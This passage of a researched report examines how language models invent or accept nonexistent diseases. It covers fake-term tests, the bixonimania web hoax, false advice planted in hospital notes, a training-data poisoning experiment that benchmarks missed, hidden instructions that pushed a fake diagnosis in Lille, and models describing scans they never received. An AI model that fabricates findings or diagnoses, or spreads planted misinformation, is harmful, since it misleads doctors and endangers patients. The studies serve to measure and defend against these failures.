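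The team also lowered the models' "temperature", a setting that controls how random their word choices are, but this made no real difference. That makes sense if a model's most likely response to an unfamiliar disease name is to explain it, because reducing the randomness would make that response even more common.

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the caution and much better with it. Perhaps GPT-5 could often detect a problem with the fake detail but still accepted it from the user unless told to be careful. Or perhaps the caution made it flag anything unusual as suspect, including real rare diseases. These rates cover only fake details, so they can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters to doctors because an assistant that flags every rare disease as suspect would be of little use in neuroradiology.

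A much larger test provides some evidence for this worry. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names, about 30,000 of them medical, by recombining pieces of real ones. Examples include "Convulorrhea" and "hemophilia lymphoma". They kept only those that never appeared in a huge collection of web pages, books and academic papers. The models that most often declined to explain the fake terms also tended to decline relatively often to explain real ones.

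The wording of the question mattered too. Across six fairly small models, answers treated a fake term as real 16.2% of the time when the models were asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when they were asked what it meant. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar disease on an AI's list will probably want to know what it looks like on a scan, a question that assumes the disease exists. Asking whether it exists is safer, though searching the medical literature is safer still.

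The models differed widely. Google's Gemma 3 gave an answer about a nonexistent term 73.3% of the time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 did so 7.3% of the time. Jung and Gonen also tested larger models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that even leading models often fail when the question presumes that the term is real.

Some of these failures may not be errors, because an exact phrase can be missing from the web even though the thing it describes is real. One of the "nonexistent" terms is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so explaining the term as a rash caused by levamisole is not obviously false.

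#### False advice in hospital notes

In February 2026 the Mount Sinai group published a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that used false advice instead of fake terms. The researchers took real hospital discharge notes and added one fabricated recommendation to each. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a note with a recommendation that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk. Several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance.

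Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai reports nine leading models and more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models, and says the models accepted false statements more often in discharge notes than in social media conversations.

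Klang's explanation is that models treat confident medical language as true. That may be right, but the Reddit myths were common, and the models had probably learned from pages that debunk them. No such pages existed for the fabricated recommendations, which the researchers had just made up. Putting the same false claim in both a discharge note and a Reddit post would show how much the format matters.

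The study also suggests that an invented disease, once a doctor accepts it, could mislead other models. If a resident writes "neurocadmiumatosis" in a patient's notes, the next doctor may ask an LLM to summarise them. The disease would then reach the model in a real clinical document, the kind of text that fooled models most in this study. The summary could present it as part of the patient's history, with no sign that another model had suggested it.

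#### What a caution can do

The group's more recent study of cautions, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026), tested 20 publicly downloadable models with instructions that conflicted with a patient's safety. Each model chose between harmful and safe actions. A brief reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

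A caution is easy to add and seems to reduce more than one kind of error, but many errors usually remain. It works by making the model less likely to accept what the user has typed, so it may not stop the model from making up a disease itself when the user's message contains no mistake.

### Diseases in published text

A false disease can also come from the web. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to show students how online text ends up in chatbots' answers. In early 2024 she and her team invented "bixonimania", a condition that supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are research papers posted online before other scientists have reviewed them.

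The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that his university and its city don't exist. According to the methods section, the whole paper was made up, including its 50 patients. The preprints included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and listed the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain from *The Simpsons*, among their funders.

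Several chatbots described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Perplexity gave figures for how common it was, according to Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*.

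Some of these answers came after people asked about bixonimania by name, so they resemble the Mount Sinai results. Others came after people described only symptoms, which is closer to what the Lille doctors experienced. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

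Osmanovic Thunström emphasises Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use to train LLMs. But Copilot was describing the disease by 13 April, weeks after the hoax began. Developers normally finish collecting training text months before they release a model, so the chatbots that answered so quickly probably found the posts through live web searches. A model that learned the hoax in training could keep repeating it after the pages come down, when a search tool may stop.

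The fake disease also fooled people. A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. According to the newsletter aicentral, the journal retracted the paper after *Nature* asked about it. The newsletter also corrects a viral claim that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. That number was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

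The preprint server has since removed both papers, and Gadget Review reports that some chatbots had improved by 2026. That improvement is weak evidence that they have become better at spotting fake diseases. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, and many news stories cover the hoax, so a chatbot only has to find one of these sources. A newly invented disease would be a better test. Neurocadmiumatosis now has the same problem, since anyone who searches for it may find articles about the Lille experiment.

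Someone could also plant false medical claims deliberately. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a model's training text. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language tests did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

Alber and colleagues then built a filter that compared the model's answers with a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The filter checked whole medical claims. Checking only whether a disease exists should be easier, so the results suggest that the name check proposed earlier could work.

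### Diseases nobody mentioned

It is much less clear how often models make up diseases without such help. In a related study, *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, including medical scans, and sent them without the pictures to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions researchers often use in tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

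The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a brain MRI that did not exist, and repeated the request 200 times. They did the same for four other kinds of medical image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, and the model sometimes gave no diagnosis, but overall it named diseases more often. Some of the diagnoses, such as melanoma and a severe type of heart attack, would call for urgent action. If a scan failed to upload, a doctor could therefore receive a detailed and alarming report even though the model had no image.

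These models had some encouragement to invent, though. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", which falsely implies that there is an X-ray and that it shows a fracture, much as users' prompts in the Mount Sinai tests contained false assumptions. The diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues highlight are also real diseases, so the models made up the evidence for them but not the names.

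Models also invent findings when the scan is really there. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* reports on a comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, on real medical images:

| Type of image | GPT-4V: at least one invented finding | GPT-5: at least one invented finding |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 51.5% | 73.8% |
| Ultrasound | 60.6% | 64.9% |
| X-ray | 19.6% | 26.4% |
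| All | 46.8% | 60% |

An invented finding can lead a doctor to the wrong disease, but that disease will usually be real. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) tested models on written cases. The models were often wrong, but the published examples contain no made-up disease names. For a patient with kidney disease, GPT-5 added atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and high uric acid, neither of which was among the physicians' main diagnoses. Another model, BianCang, gave the same traditional diagnosis, "Feiwei disease", in 42 of its 60 answers, including for a woman with breast cancer that had spread.

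No published study seems to have measured how often an LLM's list of possible diagnoses includes a disease that doesn't exist. The field has few measurements of any kind. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a literature review, found 21 relevant sources, only five of which tested models or directly studied their errors.

Kim and colleagues found no invented disease in the logs of 113 cases from the first Munich trial, which gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 3.3% of cases. The AI named an average of 7.6 diseases per case, or about 860 in total. If each name were an independent chance to invent a disease, the upper limit would be roughly 0.45% of names, or one in 225. Names in the same answer aren't independent, so the true limit is somewhat higher.

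This makes the 2% used in the earlier illustration of expert and novice doctors look too high, while 0.2% remains possible. But the estimate comes from residents diagnosing published brain MRI cases with one tool, which used GPT-4 and searched the web. A model working from memory on rarer diseases might invent more.

#### Newer models

Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the Mount Sinai fake-term test on the leading models of late 2026. In October, UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reported on a broader study in which even advanced models fell short on important measures of safety and trustworthiness in medicine.

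The most relevant recent tests of guessing aren't medical. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate varies widely between models.

These rates are easy to misread because they exclude the questions the model got right. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two models answer 70% of questions correctly, and that one guesses wrongly on half of the rest while the other does so on a tenth. The first would be wrong on 15% of all questions and the second on 3%. With a gap that large, a hospital's choice of model could matter more than any warning it shows its doctors.

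A model that often guesses may still name only real diseases. If it runs out of good candidates for a list of three, it can fill the last place with a real disease that fits badly. This is probably what usually happens, because real diseases appear in its training text far more often than any particular made-up name.

### How realistic the Lille set-up was

The least realistic part of the Lille experiment was probably that the assistant listed neurocadmiumatosis first. The chatbot that brought up bixonimania did so only after several real conditions. None of the tests above shows a model putting a nonexistent disease first when the user had not mentioned or planted it.

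The name itself is more believable as a machine's mistake. Jung and Gonen generated their fake terms automatically, and two fluent English speakers rated them about as plausible as rare real ones. These ratings are better evidence of how such names look to a novice than to a neuroradiologist, because fluent English is not medical training. But they suggest that inventing a convincing name doesn't take a clever researcher.

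The assistant would have supported its suggestion if a doctor had asked about it. This is also realistic, because models often elaborate on fake diseases without any hidden instructions. A doctor who asked a different chatbot what neurocadmiumatosis looks like might therefore not have learned that it was fake either.

If a model makes up a disease by chance, the doctor might catch the error by asking the same question in a new conversation, where the disease may not appear again. In Lille, the hidden instructions would have kept bringing neurocadmiumatosis back. A repeated answer can still be wrong, however. In the test of unsafe instructions that Nordqvist describes, the models gave the same type of answer all ten times in 80.4% of the repeated trials.

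The Lille set-up most closely resembles an assistant that has picked up a false disease from the web or through tampering. Osmanovic Thunström needed only two blog posts and two absurd preprints to get bixonimania into several chatbots. An invented brain disease might need even less, because few pages about rare diseases would compete with it. The assistant could then cite a fake paper as evidence. Chanda's physicians abandoned correct answers far more often when a citation seemed to support the wrong one, so doctors might accept a disease from a fake paper more readily than the Lille doctors accepted neurocadmiumatosis, unless they opened the paper and read that its patients were made up.

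## Surveys and incident reports: how often this could happen in practice

An LLM can mislead a trainee with an invented disease only if the trainee asks it about a diagnosis. Three surveys give some idea of how many French trainees use AI, though none focused on radiology residents.

### French trainees

In autumn 2024, researchers in Toulouse surveyed general-practice residents and the doctors who supervise them. The team received replies from 175 of 298 residents (59%) and from 402 of the 522 supervisors (77%) at the meetings where it gave out the questionnaire. About 24% of the residents and 20% of the supervisors had used AI in their medical practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer had used it to decide on treatment in a complex case (11% of residents and 7% of supervisors).

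The questions were about AI in general, so some of this use may not have involved LLMs. Use has probably grown since 2024. Among the residents, 47% thought AI could help with diagnosis, about twice the share who had used it for anything at work.

In the survey, only 28% of supervisors said they were familiar with AI in clinical practice, compared with 45% of residents. A supervisor who has never used an LLM may not suspect that a strange entry on a resident's list came from one. But knowing medicine probably matters more than knowing AI for catching the mistake, since a supervisor can reject a nonexistent disease without knowing where the resident got it.

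*Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements*, by Kotzki, Massonnet Turner and colleagues, reports higher figures from a year later. They surveyed students of medicine, nursing, pharmacy, midwifery and physiotherapy at a university in Grenoble between July and September 2025. Of the 388 who answered, 204 (53%) had used generative AI, which produces text or images, during a placement. Among the medical students, 33 of 69 (48%) had.

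That is twice the Toulouse figure for residents, but the two are hard to compare. The Grenoble team invited about 4,553 students, and only 8.5% replied. Among medical students, the response rate was 3.1%. Students who use AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it. If users were twice as likely to reply as non-users, the true share among medical students would be about 31% instead of 48%. Some students may also have hidden their use because they weren't sure it was allowed, although the survey was anonymous.

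The Grenoble survey is more useful on what students do with these tools. The percentages below are shares of the 204 users:

| Task | Ever | At least weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting information | 78% | 26% |
| Searching for publications | 75% | 23% |
| Translating | 71% | 9% |
| Writing reports or articles | 69% | 13% |
| Simulating clinical cases | 55% | 15% |
| Drafting documents for patients | 38% | 6% |
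| Preparing to talk to patients | 38% | 7% |

These tasks don't include asking for a diagnosis, so the survey doesn't measure how often students do that. The best hint is that 96 of the users (47%) had entered real medical data into the AI, though perhaps only to translate a letter or tidy up a note. Forty-eight (24%) had at least once entered something that could identify a patient.

Students who felt better prepared were more likely to use the tools, from 9% of those who rated their own readiness lowest to 76% of those who rated it highest. Kotzki and colleagues point out that these ratings measure how ready students feel, not how competent they are. Only 18 of 372 students (5%) agreed that staff had training in the clinical use of these tools.

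*Perceptions, Attitudes, and Use of AI by Medical Students*, a national survey by Paris, Garrouste and Abensur Vuillaume, covers students closer to residency. It analyses 1,342 replies, collected in May and June 2025, from students in their fourth to sixth years, who split their time between classes and hospital work. Only about 5% of a population of about 25,000 took part. Lille students sent 299 of the replies (22%), more than those of any other medical school. The 245 sixth-year students would normally have started residency that autumn, so they are roughly the same generation as the newest residents at the time of the Lille experiment.

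In their written comments, these students mostly described using AI to study, by making flashcards, condensing their notes and asking how diseases work. One Lille student saw its value as a diagnostic aid, "especially in radiology". Studying with an LLM has its own risk, because a student who learns a false fact about a disease, or the name of a disease that does not exist, may later recognise it as something they were taught.

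Paris and colleagues also asked the students to define AI, and judged 5% of the definitions correct and 57% incorrect. The marking was strict: one answer they quote as a misconception describes a computer program that uses machine learning to generate information from data, which is nearly right. Another student called AI "a search engine that knows almost everything". That mistake could matter, because search engines link to pages that somebody wrote. Someone who thinks an LLM works the same way would reasonably assume that any disease it names appears on a page somewhere.

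### What clinicians say they have seen

Kim, Jeong and colleagues, who proposed the broad definition of medical hallucination mentioned earlier, also surveyed 70 clinicians in 2025. Of these, 91.8% said they had encountered a medical hallucination. (That is not a whole number of people out of 70, so some of them probably skipped the question.)

The survey counted clinicians who had seen a hallucination, not the share of answers that contained one. A clinician who uses an LLM often will eventually see it make a mistake, even if mistakes are rare. If 1% of answers contained a hallucination and clinicians noticed every one, about 92% of them would have seen at least one after reading 250 answers each (1 − 0.99^250). If 10% of answers contained one, it would take only about 24 answers to reach the same share, so the survey result fits both rates.

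The sample probably also pushed the figure up, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI errors are more likely to use AI heavily, or to have had a bad experience with it, than those who ignore the invitation. The broad definition covers any misleading medical content, so a clinician could answer yes without ever having seen an invented disease.

There is also a bias toward undercounting, because clinicians can report only the hallucinations they notice. If the Lille researchers had asked the 18 doctors who accepted the nonexistent disease whether the assistant had made anything up, most would presumably have said no.

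### An AI tool inside the patient record

Checking an AI's output against the source avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the user noticed. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint in which Bodanki and colleagues checked a tool called IP Insights this way at a group of seven hospitals. The tool summarises a patient's notes inside Epic, a widely used electronic patient record system.

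The "twelve percent" in the headline is a share of statements, not of summaries. The researchers built an automated detector that split 671 summaries into 40,452 short statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. On average, that is about seven of the 60 statements in each summary. If the errors were spread at all evenly, nearly every summary contained at least one.

The detector could be wrong too. When the team compared it with physicians' judgements on 295 statements, the two agreed on all but nine (96.95%). Assuming the detector did equally well elsewhere, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and nearly 15% if all nine were misses. Either rate is high, although the 295 statements came from only five summaries.

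Yesil Science calls the flagged statements fabricated but doesn't break them down by type, so a wrong date and an imaginary illness would presumably count the same. The tool's task also differs from the one in Lille. A doctor can check a summary against the notes because it should contain only what is in them, while a list of possible diagnoses is supposed to include ideas that aren't in the notes yet.

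The tool read an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. A doctor could therefore be relying on a summary that omits the finding that rules out a disease.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 45.9% were comfortable relying on the tool's output with little verification. That seems like a lot of trust when a typical summary contains seven suspect statements, and it is perhaps more worrying than the error rate. Yesil Science treats the figure as a sign of deep scepticism because it is less than half.

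When the researchers used the tool to generate a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Clinicians could therefore do a quick check by generating a second summary and looking up any detail that appears in only one version, though some errors would appear in both.

Other hospital pilots have found far less made-up content. In one small trial of AI-written summaries, reported by epocrates, the most common problems were missing information (25%) and factual mistakes (20%), while made-up content was rare (2%). Different definitions may explain part of the gap. If the detector in the seven-hospital study counted every unsupported statement as a hallucination, it would have included many errors that were classed as factual mistakes in the smaller trial.

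A pilot at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, is closer to the Lille study's question because it shows what residents did with the errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the hospital tried an AI summary tool on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of the physician-written ones, although senior physicians who then reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts.

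The residents seem to have made fewer changes to the AI's drafts because the polished writing made them less careful. If the drafts had been better, the senior physicians should have found fewer errors in them. The pilot is also modest evidence that review by a senior doctor works, since the senior physicians noticed errors the residents had missed. But they were looking for errors as part of a study, and may be less thorough on a busy ward.

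### Medication incidents in France

In November 2026, the French medicines agency (ANSM) warned in a notice, *Médicaments et traitements*, that an AI's advice on medicines can be dangerous. The agency had counted eight cases of adverse effects since 2024 in people who had followed such advice, one of whom needed hospital treatment.

The people using the AI were patients, not doctors (Loupia, 2026, *L’ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l’IA pour doser les médicaments*). Most of the cases were dosing errors (Claereboudt, 2026, *Surdosages, erreurs médicamenteuses*). They included overdoses of paracetamol and people taking too much migraine medicine (Jonniaux, 2026, *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA*). The cases show that people act on what an AI tells them, sometimes with serious results, but they are not evidence about doctors or invented diseases.

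France's regional monitoring centres recorded 58,934 cases of adverse effects in 2025, according to ANSM's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026). Even if all eight AI cases had happened that year, they would have made up only about one in 7,400 cases.

But the true number is likely to be higher, as Jonniaux notes. A case is counted only if somebody reports the adverse effect and mentions the AI. Someone who took too much paracetamol on a chatbot's advice may be too embarrassed to say so, and a doctor treating an overdose may not think to ask. Pharmacologists are starting to pay attention, and five French monitoring centres, including the one at Lille University Hospital, contributed to a paper on the subject, *When generative AI goes off the rails* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026).

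This system records the effects of medicines, so it would miss most of the kind of harm that the Lille experiment points to. A needless cadmium test or a repeat MRI would appear in it only if a drug, such as the contrast agent, had made the patient ill.

None of the incidents above involves a doctor acting on a disease that doesn't exist. The bixonimania hoax comes closest, but the researchers who described that condition in a medical journal weren't treating anyone for it.

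Such a case would be hard to document. The doctor orders a test for the invented disease, the test comes back negative, and the doctor rules the disease out. Nobody has any reason to ask whether the disease was real. The patient's record might show the test but not that an LLM had suggested the disease. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

### An illustrative calculation

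For an invented disease to harm a patient, the LLM has to invent it, the doctor has to accept it, and somebody has to act on it. The probability of all three is:

P(invention) × P(acceptance, if invented) × P(action, if accepted)

The Lille experiment measured only acceptance, which was 69% among beginners. The other values in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them. Each figure is the number of times a doctor would act on an invented disease per 100,000 lists of possible diagnoses that beginners request.

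| Lists containing an invented disease (assumed) | Doctors act on 5% of those they accept (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 35 | 138 | 346 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 | 14 | 35 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

The largest figure is a thousand times the smallest, and uncertainty about the acceptance rate accounts for little of that range. The 95% interval for beginners runs from 50% to 84%, which would move the middle figure of 14 only to between 10 and 17. Repeating the Lille experiment with ten times as many doctors would therefore do little to narrow the estimate.

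The range for invention is wide because little is known about it. The Munich logs are compatible with a rate as high as about 3%, so the top row of the table is not the worst case. The bottom row is a guess at how a careful model might do.

The range for action is also guesswork. The Lille accepters' median confidence of 37% suggests that some of them would have ordered a test. But a doctor who wants to test for an unfamiliar disease usually has to look up how, and that search should reveal that the disease doesn't exist. Neurocadmiumatosis is an exception because its name suggests a blood test for cadmium. A doctor might also ask the same LLM which test to order and get an answer.

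Suppose a hospital has 20 beginners who each request five lists a week for 46 weeks of the year, for a total of 4,600 lists. With the middle values in the table, a doctor there would act on an invented disease about twice every three years. With the highest values it would happen 16 times a year, and with the lowest about once in 60 years. The number of lists is an assumption, because the French surveys covered whether trainees use AI but not how often they ask it for a diagnosis.

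Most of these actions would be extra tests rather than injuries, so even fewer patients would come to serious harm. Review by senior doctors would reduce that number further. If they removed half of the invented diseases before anyone acted on them, every figure in the table would halve.

Multiplying the Lille acceptance rate by an invention rate could give too low a figure, because it assumes that doctors are equally likely to accept an invented disease on any scan. A model is probably most likely to invent a disease when the case is rare and difficult, which is also when a beginner can think of the fewest alternatives. Beginners' acceptance rate in practice could therefore be above 69%. It could be lower if models usually put an invented disease near the bottom of a list, instead of at the top as in Lille.

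A hospital could estimate the invention rate with fairly little work by saving the lists its LLM produces, looking up every disease name in a medical catalogue and having a specialist check any that are missing. If about 3,800 lists contained no invented disease, the upper limit of the 95% interval would be 1 in 1,000, which would rule out the top row of the table. Measuring how often doctors act on an invented disease they have accepted would be harder, because somebody would have to find out why the doctor ordered each test.
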